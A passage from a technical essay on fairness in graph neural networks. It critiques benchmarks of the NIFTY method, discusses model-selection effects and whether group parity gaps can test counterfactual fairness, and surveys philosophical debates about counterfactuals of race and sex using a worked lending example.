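On Bail, the MLP was ten points more accurate than NIFTY, and its parity gap was less than a sixth as large. It also beat NIFTY on both measures on Credit. NIFTY's gaps were smaller than the GCN's on these graphs. But most of the GCN's gap came from averaging over artificial edges, and a lender could avoid that by not building the graph.

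The MLP did not beat the fairness methods on every measure, although Qian and colleagues write that it did. On German, NIFTY had a smaller parity gap than the MLP. On Bail, their equal opportunity gaps were almost identical, at 4.42 points for the MLP and 4.47 for NIFTY.

German and Credit are also poor tests of accuracy. Approving every client would be correct for 70.0 per cent of clients in German and 77.9 per cent in Credit, and would reduce both group gaps to zero. Compared with this baseline, all three models were at most 1.5 percentage points more accurate on German and were less accurate on Credit.

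The other three datasets contain real social ties. On Pokec-z and Pokec-n, the task is to predict a user's field of work, with region as the sensitive attribute. NBA links about 400 basketball players who interact on Twitter, and the task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median salary, with nationality as the sensitive attribute. Edges improved accuracy on these datasets, where the GCN was 2.7 to 4.7 points more accurate than the MLP. This contradicts Qian and colleagues' conclusion that edges provide little meaningful information in all six datasets. But NIFTY was less accurate than the MLP on all three and had a smaller parity gap only on Pokec-n.

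### Graphs with a known amount of bias

Qian and colleagues then built graphs whose edges both help prediction and carry bias. In the synthetic graphs, Syn-1 and Syn-2, they first drew a group and a label for each of 5,000 people, then gave each person features that reflect the label and features that reflect the group. They made the probability of an edge between two people depend on both people's groups and labels, so that contacts were more informative for some groups than for others.

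They also altered the three older graphs. For the new German graph, they removed 4,000 edges between people who shared a group but had different labels, and added 2,500 between people who shared both. This raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5 to 82.1 per cent. Because they used the true labels to choose the edges, results on the new graph show how well a method performs when edges are informative, but they don't show how informative the edges in a bank's real data would be.

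Two more graphs come from Twitter. Sport links professional athletes who follow each other, and the task is to predict whether each athlete plays basketball or baseball, with race as the sensitive attribute. Occupation links users in computer science and psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

The second column of the next table gives the parity gap that a perfect predictor would have, calculated from the label counts. The other columns again show accuracy and ΔSP.

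| Dataset | Gap in true labels | MLP | GCN | NIFTY with GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-1 | 0.7 | 78.8 / 1.8 | 87.0 / 11.0 | 80.2 / 15.8 |
| Syn-2 | 11.7 | 71.0 / 10.5 | 79.0 / 22.0 | 73.1 / 31.9 |
| New German | 7.5 | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 74.4 / 4.3 |
| New Bail | 7.5 | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 80.5 / 5.4 |
| New Credit | 5.6 | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 75.7 / 6.9 |
| Sport | 85.5 | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 89.0 / 70.2 |
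| Occupation | 33.5 | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 78.1 / 20.9 |

NIFTY did best on the new German graph, where it was more accurate than the MLP and had a smaller gap. On both synthetic graphs, its gap was larger than the plain GCN's, while FairGNN, the adversarial method that Agarwal and colleagues had called FairGCN, reduced the gap to 1.8 points on Syn-1 and 1.2 on Syn-2. Qian and colleagues don't explain why NIFTY's gap was larger. Flipping the attribute would leave the group-related features and the edges unchanged, so plenty of evidence about the group would remain. However, they don't mention a separate column for the attribute when describing how they constructed the features, so it is unclear what NIFTY flipped.

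The large gaps on Sport have a different cause, which is that 92 per cent of one racial group in the dataset play baseball and only 7 per cent of the other do. Any model that predicted baseball at the same rate for both groups would be wrong about more than 42 per cent of the players. NIFTY had a smaller gap but was six points less accurate, and it is hard to see how the correct predictions had harmed anyone.

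### Choosing which model to report

A training run of 1,000 rounds produces 1,000 slightly different models, and researchers have to choose one of them. They usually do so with validation data, which they set aside for this purpose. Qian and colleagues found three rules in use and applied each to NIFTY with GCN on German:

| Rule | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group gaps above preset accuracy and AUC thresholds | 69.2 | 2.58 | 0.63 |
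| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6 | 5.55 | 1.02 |

The parity gap can thus triple even when the method and accuracy stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues selected the NIFTY model by lowest loss and the FairGCN model by highest AUC, so part of the difference between the two may come from the selection rule.

A zero gap can also result from how a model is selected. When Qian and colleagues picked the FairGNN model with the highest AUC on the NBA data, both group gaps were zero because the model gave every player a negative prediction. Their own selection rule keeps only models whose accuracy, AUC and F1 score are all at least 90 to 95 per cent of the best values reached in training, then picks the one with the smallest sum of group gaps.

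A second run of the test in the paper's appendix suggests that chance matters as much as the rule. In that run, the lowest-loss rule gave a gap of 1.09 points on German instead of 8.16, moving it from the worst of the three rules to the best. The accuracies in both runs are multiples of 0.4 per cent, which fits a test set of 250 people. With the groups in their usual proportions, one would have about 172 people and the other about 78. If a lender approved 80 per cent of applicants regardless of gender, the measured gap in such a sample would still average about 4.4 points, because ΔSP counts a difference in either direction as positive. Chance alone could therefore produce NIFTY's gap of 4.79 points on German, as well as many of the small differences between methods on this dataset.

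### Ten methods on seven graphs

NIFTY looks better in a larger comparison. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods on seven graphs, with three runs each. They used the three similarity graphs, the two Pokec graphs, and two coauthorship networks, where the task was to predict a researcher's field and the sensitive attribute was the continent of their institution.

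NIFTY had smaller ΔSP and ΔEO than the plain GNN on all seven graphs. On Pokec-n, for example, ΔSP fell from 14.7 to 2.4 points, while AUC fell only from 67.1 to 66.8 per cent. AUC fell most on German, by 4.4 points, and rose slightly on Recidivism. NIFTY also ran on every graph, whereas two competing methods ran out of memory on four of them. The flip has this practical advantage because it needs only altered copies of the data.

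The comparison includes no MLP, so it can't show whether the graph was worth using. On German, NIFTY's ΔSP was only 0.26 points, but its accuracy was 64.1 per cent, about six points lower than approving everybody would achieve. Dong and colleagues also found that performance differed more between groups with NIFTY than with the plain GNN on four of the seven graphs. On the smaller co-authorship network, this gap was 0.3 points with the plain GNN and 4.7 with NIFTY.

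Dong and colleagues classify NIFTY as a group fairness method and do not report its flip rate or any other counterfactual measure. Qian and colleagues also report only group gaps. Both benchmarks therefore evaluate NIFTY on group fairness, which it does not directly optimize.

### NIFTY in recent comparisons

Researchers still use NIFTY as a baseline. In their 2026 paper on FairSNR, Liu and colleagues ran it five times on each of four graphs. The next table shows their results beside the earlier ones, all with GCN. Each cell gives ΔSP for the plain GNN, then for NIFTY.

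| Graph | Agarwal and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 41.9 → 15.1 | 36.7 → 4.8 | 32.4 → 0.3 | 33.8 → 5.7 |
| Bail | 8.5 → 3.2 | 7.4 → 5.0 | 8.5 → 7.9 | – |
| Credit | 10.8 → 12.4 | 11.5 → 8.6 | 20.6 → 12.5 | 12.5 → 11.7 |
| Pokec-z | – | 4.8 → 3.5 | 10.4 → 2.5 | 7.0 → 3.1 |
| Pokec-n | – | 7.8 → 5.7 | 14.7 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 7.0 |

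NIFTY narrowed the gap in 16 of these 17 comparisons, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent for GCN, but its size varies. On Pokec-n, the reduction ranges from 0.2 to 12.3 points, mostly because the plain GNN's gap varies. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* reports a fourth pair of values for that graph, 3.75 and 1.22.

Experimental settings differ between papers. Dong and colleagues list about 200,000 edges for Credit and 729,129 for Pokec-n, while Qian and colleagues list 1.4 million and 517,047. The number of runs and the rule for choosing a model also vary. Readers therefore can't compare a gap from one paper with a gap from another, and a new method's advantage over NIFTY is meaningful only if the same researchers ran both methods.

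The choice of GNN also matters. In 2022, *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* paired each method with three GNNs because GNNs may differ in how much they reveal about the sensitive attribute.

That 2022 paper classifies NIFTY as a method that reduces bias by altering the graph or its features. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* found that on Pokec-n, NIFTY narrowed the gap when used with GCN but widened it slightly with GIN (from 3.71 to 3.84 points) and GraphSAGE (from 3.09 to 3.84).

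*Causality-Inspired Disentanglement for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced CDFG in 2025, used GraphSAGE throughout. On Bail, NIFTY reduced ΔSP from 8.14 points with plain GraphSAGE to 5.96, and accuracy fell from 87.4 to 80.1 per cent. In the 2021 results for the same graph and GNN, NIFTY raised ΔSP from 1.82 to 6.43 points. NIFTY's ΔSP is about 6 points in both papers, so whether it helped or hurt depends on the ΔSP measured for plain GraphSAGE.

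Newer methods have much smaller reported gaps than NIFTY, but some of these are hard to interpret. On Credit, CDFG had a ΔSP of 0.44 points, compared with 8.09 for NIFTY. However, its accuracy of 77.7 per cent and F1 score of 87.3 were slightly below the 77.9 and 87.6 or so from approving everybody, which would also leave no gap. CDFG's result on Bail is more convincing, since its reported accuracy of 89.2 per cent is far above the 62 per cent from giving everyone the more common label.

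### Can group gaps test counterfactual fairness?

Almost all of this evidence consists of gaps between groups, so its value depends on what those gaps show about counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same.

Half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument is sound. If the noise U is independent of the sensitive attribute, a counterfactually fair prediction has the same distribution whichever group we assign people to. Averaging over everyone in each group then gives equal rates of positive predictions. Under this assumption, a predictor with a parity gap is not counterfactually fair, and they propose using the gap as a simple test. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a model of university admissions without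 confounding.

The other half is the claim that any predictor with parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. The proof names the predictor's output U and defines a new predictor that returns U. Parity makes U independent of the group, and changing the group leaves U unchanged, so the new predictor meets the definition.

A hypothetical lender illustrates the flaw in the proof. Suppose an applicant's savings score is X = 2S + U, where S is the applicant's group (0 or 1) and U takes the values 1 to 5 equally often in both groups. The lender approves group 1 applicants with scores of 6 or 7 and group 0 applicants with scores of 1 or 2. It approves 40 per cent of each group, so parity holds. Omar, who is in group 1 and has U = 5, scores 7 and gets a loan. In group 0 he would have scored 5 and been refused. Under the proof's reasoning, "approved by this lender" would count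 as a trait that Omar keeps in either group, so the lender would count as fair.

Silva argues that the proof is wrong because it treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. He also argues that for any predictor that satisfies parity, someone could choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor unfair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once a causal model is given. Their result is for someone who has only the predictor and may choose the model. But a lender who may choose the model after seeing the predictions can justify almost anything, so Silva's argument is more convincing.

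Rosenblatt and Witter also propose that a fair method should preserve the order of people within each group, which would rule out the lender's method above. If the lender instead approved the top 40 per cent of each group, it would approve everyone with U of at least 4 and satisfy both parity and counterfactual fairness. As in the earlier example of ratings within groups, this holds only if the same U determines a person's score in both groups.

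Counterfactual fairness implies parity only under certain conditions. Kusner and colleagues derive parity for cases where the noise U can be calculated exactly from a person's file. If the lender can only estimate U, and the estimates are rougher for one group, their spread may differ between groups, and one group may pass a cut-off more often. The implication also fails when there are shared causes or selection. In the earlier example of two towns, a counterfactually fair model had a parity gap because town affected both religion and friendships. Selection is present in the Recidivism data, which cover only defendants whom courts released, and in the German data, which cover only people who were already clients of a bank.

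A gap in those datasets therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, a violation of counterfactual fairness, and a small gap doesn't show that a model is fair. Syn-1 allows a better test because Qian and colleagues drew its groups and labels independently, so nothing confounds the attribute and no selection took place. The gaps on Syn-1, 15.8 points for NIFTY and 11.0 for the plain GCN, are strong evidence that neither model's predictions were counterfactually fair. NIFTY also did not reliably improve on an ordinary GNN in the tests of GEAR and CAF, which used other synthetic graphs where researchers could compute counterfactuals directly.

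## Which influences of the attribute should be removed?

A lender who trains a model by flipping the sensitive attribute assumes that "Vera, but in the other group" describes a definite alternative. Philosophers and legal scholars dispute this for race and sex. By changing only the recorded attribute, the lender also treats it as the only unfair influence. That is a moral judgement about lending that no measurement on the graph can test.

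### Can someone's race change while the rest stays the same?

In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) agrees that differences like these can be discrimination, but denies that anyone has isolated the effect of race.

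On this view, race is a system of social meanings and practices that slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools built up over centuries. It shapes a person's education, neighbourhood and job long before they apply for a loan, so we can't change their race when they apply without changing their past. Race also affects what the other facts in an application mean. An employer who knows that the city's schools are segregated and unequal may read the same high-school diploma differently for a Black and a white applicant. If we remove all these influences, only physical markers such as skin colour remain. Kohler-Hausmann argues that disliking people for those markers alone would be like disliking them for their freckles, which is unkind but not a reason to have discrimination law.

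Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the same objection at causal diagrams, which assume *modularity*, meaning that any one causal link can be changed without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causes from constituents. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule rather than cause it. In their main analogy, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from them. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as which subjects men and women apply to study, are likewise part of what sex means as a social status.

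This objection goes further than the earlier one that a flip leaves out the attribute's descendants, which could be addressed by recomputing savings and friendships. If friendships within a congregation are part of what it means to belong to a religion, the causal graph should not have an arrow from religion to those friendships, and recomputing them does not capture an effect of religion.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to Nora, a Latina loan applicant. They ask which theory of race allows a version of Nora who is not Latina but is otherwise the same. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction that we keep as a category to fight injustice, they doubt that it can vary separately from that purpose. This leaves perhaps only the view that race is a biological trait,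 which they call scientifically outdated. Part of their criticism, however, fits a flip much better than it fits the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness. They describe counterfactual fairness as assuming that a person's other features stay the same, but Kusner and colleagues recompute every descendant of the attribute.

The objection is also weaker for some attributes in the standard graphs. The attribute in the Pokec graphs is region, and we don't need a theory of social categories to say what it would mean for someone to have moved to a different region. It is much harder to say what the corresponding change would mean for race in the Bail graph or gender in the German graph.

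### Changing what the decision-maker sees

One reply, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. The subject of the experiment is then the employer or lender, and the treatment is what that person perceives about the applicant, so nobody has to imagine the applicant with a different life. The treatment also happens at a definite time, so everything that happened before the decision-maker learned the applicant's race can stay fixed.

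Researchers can run this experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés to which they had randomly assigned typically Black or white names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that résumés with white names received 50 per cent more callbacks, and that better résumés raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones.

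In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2021), Weinberger thinks that talk of perceptions complicates a simple hiring experiment. The experimenters changed the name on an application, and we can interpret the result without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or what each one thought. The name matters because employers take it as a signal of race. Weinberger also points out that perceived race cannot replace race throughout a causal model. Race may affect hiring because the employer identifies it, but also because earlier discrimination kept the applicant from gaining qualifications, and the current employer's perception can't explain why those qualifications are missing.

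In a later article, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) respond that perceiving race involves much more than registering a cue. They cite experiments in which names common among Black Americans also triggered beliefs about income and criminal records. Making two files identical doesn't remove such beliefs. Suppose a prosecutor reads that a Black and a white suspect were both arrested in the same poor, mostly Black neighbourhood. The files match on location, but the prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there surprising and the Black suspect's unremarkable. Researchers must therefore decide which similarities should lead to equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard this as a moral decision that no statistical method can make for them.

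Mossé and colleagues try to keep causal models while accepting that race is socially constructed. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. In their account, race is related to its constituents roughly as red is to crimson. Changing someone's race means changing some of the lower-level features that make it up, and race causes worse treatment if such a change alters the outcome. This answers the objection that causal models can't represent race, but it doesn't settle which features belong to race. For example, a test for direct discrimination should hold savings fixed if they are separate from group membership, but vary them if they are part of it. Mossé and colleagues leave that choice to moral and empirical argument, and ask only that modellers state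 it.

### What the narrower claim supports

The reply that appeals to perception works better for a GNN than for a person. A human lender who reads a different name may imagine an applicant who differs in other ways too, but for a GNN the attribute is a column of numbers, and a 1 can be changed to a 0 exactly. If the flip leaves the score unchanged, we can conclude, without a theory of race, that the recorded group makes no difference to this model's output given the rest of this applicant's file.

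A flip test shows less than the résumé experiment does. Bertrand and Mullainathan controlled everything the employer saw, so the name could be the main signal of race. In the lender's graph, a person's contacts can still reveal their group after the sensitive attribute is flipped. Weinberger mentions *redlining*, in which lenders disadvantage minorities by treating their postal districts differently, without looking at anyone's race. A lender who did this using contacts instead of postal districts would pass a flip test.

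A model that fails the test isn't necessarily unfair either, as the rule X − 2S ≥ 4 shows. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a prosecutor who similarly corrects for Black people's higher risk of arrest when reading their arrest records. Whether that is discrimination depends on what one thinks suspects of different races are owed. Kohler-Hausmann makes the same point about résumé experiments, which she thinks do provide evidence of discrimination. People find these experiments convincing because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. A flip test on a lending model relies on a similar belief about applicants with the same savings and contacts.

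### Fair and unfair routes

Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) gives a way to write such beliefs into the definition. Someone first sorts the causal routes from the attribute to the decision into fair and unfair ones. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had their attribute been different along the unfair routes only:

P( Ŷ(s′ on unfair routes, s on fair routes) = y | X = x, S = s ) = P( Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s )

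The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also discuss. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places. If we regard the influence of sex through choice of department as fair, we change the applicant's sex only where it affects the decision directly and keep the department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe this direct effect as the difference it would make if everyone reported one sex rather than the other on the form while applying to the same department as before.

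Flipping the sensitive attribute while holding everything else fixed affects the prediction only through the direct route. Flip-based fairness is therefore path-specific fairness in which only that route counts as unfair. The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness instead counts every route as unfair.

A lender could also remove only some of the attribute's influences. Suppose that, of the two points that group 1 membership adds to the savings score, one comes from employers who pay group 0 less for the same work and the other from a difference in occupations that the lender considers acceptable. Vera's comparison score is then 4, between the 5 of her flipped record and the 3 of her true counterfactual. Chiappa's method corrects data that the attribute has adversely affected along unfair routes and decides from the corrected data. A group 0 applicant with a score of 3 would get back the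 point lost to unfair pay, so the lender would treat the score as 4. Ceragioli and Primiero would instead discard the savings score because the attribute influences it.

This flexibility requires more causal knowledge. Even if group membership caused all of a two-point gap between the groups, we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it came through pay and how much through occupation.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject dividing the attribute's influence into routes. They ask us to imagine a society that gives no meaning to earlobe shape, where one admissions officer dislikes attached earlobes. They argue that refusing applicants for their earlobes would be irrational, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is. Sex matters because it already affects careers and choices of subject, and these are the "indirect effects" that the analyst sets aside to find the direct one. They also doubt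 that we learn much about present-day admissions by asking how a university would treat women if women and men applied to mathematics equally often.

This is a good argument against treating a zero direct effect as proof that a lender doesn't discriminate. It is a weaker objection to calculating that effect, because a trained model takes the recorded group, the savings scores and the edges as separate inputs, and anyone with access to the model can change one of them and see how the model's output changes.

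### Four routes to Vera's score

Suppose the lender's model adds one point to the savings score of everyone recorded in group 1, then averages as before. Vera, Omar and Lucia are all in group 1, so their scores of 5, 7 and 3 become 6, 8 and 4. Vera's final score is ½ · 6 + ½ · 6 = 6. Suppose also that Vera would never have met Omar if she had been in group 0. In the table, one route changes at a time.

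| Route | Change in Vera's score | Does flipping Vera block it? | Does a global flip block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her recorded group | −0.5 | yes | only in combination with her contacts' records |
| Her group, through her savings | −1 | no | no |
| Her group, through her ties | −1 | no | no |
| Her contacts' groups | −1.5 | no | only the 0.5 that comes from their records |

In the last row, we assume that Omar and Lucia would remain Vera's contacts if their groups changed. "Block" means that training penalises the model for responding to changes along that route. Under a global flip, the effects of Vera's record and her contacts' records can still cancel each other out.

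The law provides the strongest case for blocking the route through **her recorded group**. An article in Phenomenal World (2019) says Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with an American ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. Under that ruling, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of another race if "everything else had been the same". Mossé and colleagues recount that in 2020 the US Supreme Court said its test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The case for keeping the route is that a model may need the record to interpret the other data correctly, as in X − 2S. Kasirzadeh and Smart note that medical researchers use race and gender openly for similar reasons, for example in work on prostate cancer screening. The model in this example adds a point for group 1, which enlarges the advantage instead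 of correcting it, so the case for blocking is strong here.

If employers paid group 0 less because of prejudice, a lender who rewards savings passes that prejudice on to applicants who did nothing to deserve it. But savings help people repay, wherever the money came from, and a lender who ignores a real shortfall may approve loans that borrowers can't afford, which harms the borrowers too. The lender's responsibility for the earlier prejudice is also in question. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, a decision-maker is accountable for one encounter and not for everything that came before it. They concede, in a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". The lender can block the part of the attribute's influence through savings that comes from unfair pay and keep the rest.

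A lender who rewards Vera for knowing Omar rewards her for belonging to an association that excludes equally careful applicants from group 0. Ma and colleagues treat the influence of race on people's social relations as a source of bias for a similar reason, and the parallel with redlining is close. But some ties are real resources. If Omar would cover a missed payment, Vera is a safer borrower because of him, however they met. This argument for counting ties applies only when edges represent relationships, so it doesn't apply to the German, Bail and Credit graphs, whose edges record only similarity.

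**Her contacts' groups.** An applicant has even less control over other people's race than over the consequences of their own. This influence can also harm people in either group, since a member of group 1 whose friends are mostly in group 0 would lose points for those friendships. Chiappa's definition, like the 2017 one, changes only the applicant's own attribute, so removing this influence requires the wider definition of Ma and colleagues. The best argument for keeping part of the influence is that applicants with no borrowing history might get a loan only because their contacts have savings and repay on time. That is a reason to use Omar's savings, which account for some of the 1.5 points, but not to add a point for his recorded group, unless the model needs the record to correct his savings as X − 2S corrects Vera's.

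The routes can also overlap. Ma and colleagues leave arrows between features and edges out of their diagram for simplicity, but acknowledge in a footnote that such effects may exist. They do exist in the earlier example, where the lender connects applicants with similar savings scores, so Vera's group affects her edges through her savings. To keep the savings route and block the route through ties, the lender has to compare Vera with someone who has a savings score of 5 but the contacts of someone with a score of 3. The lender can compute the result because it knows its own rule for drawing edges, but no applicant in that graph could have such a record.
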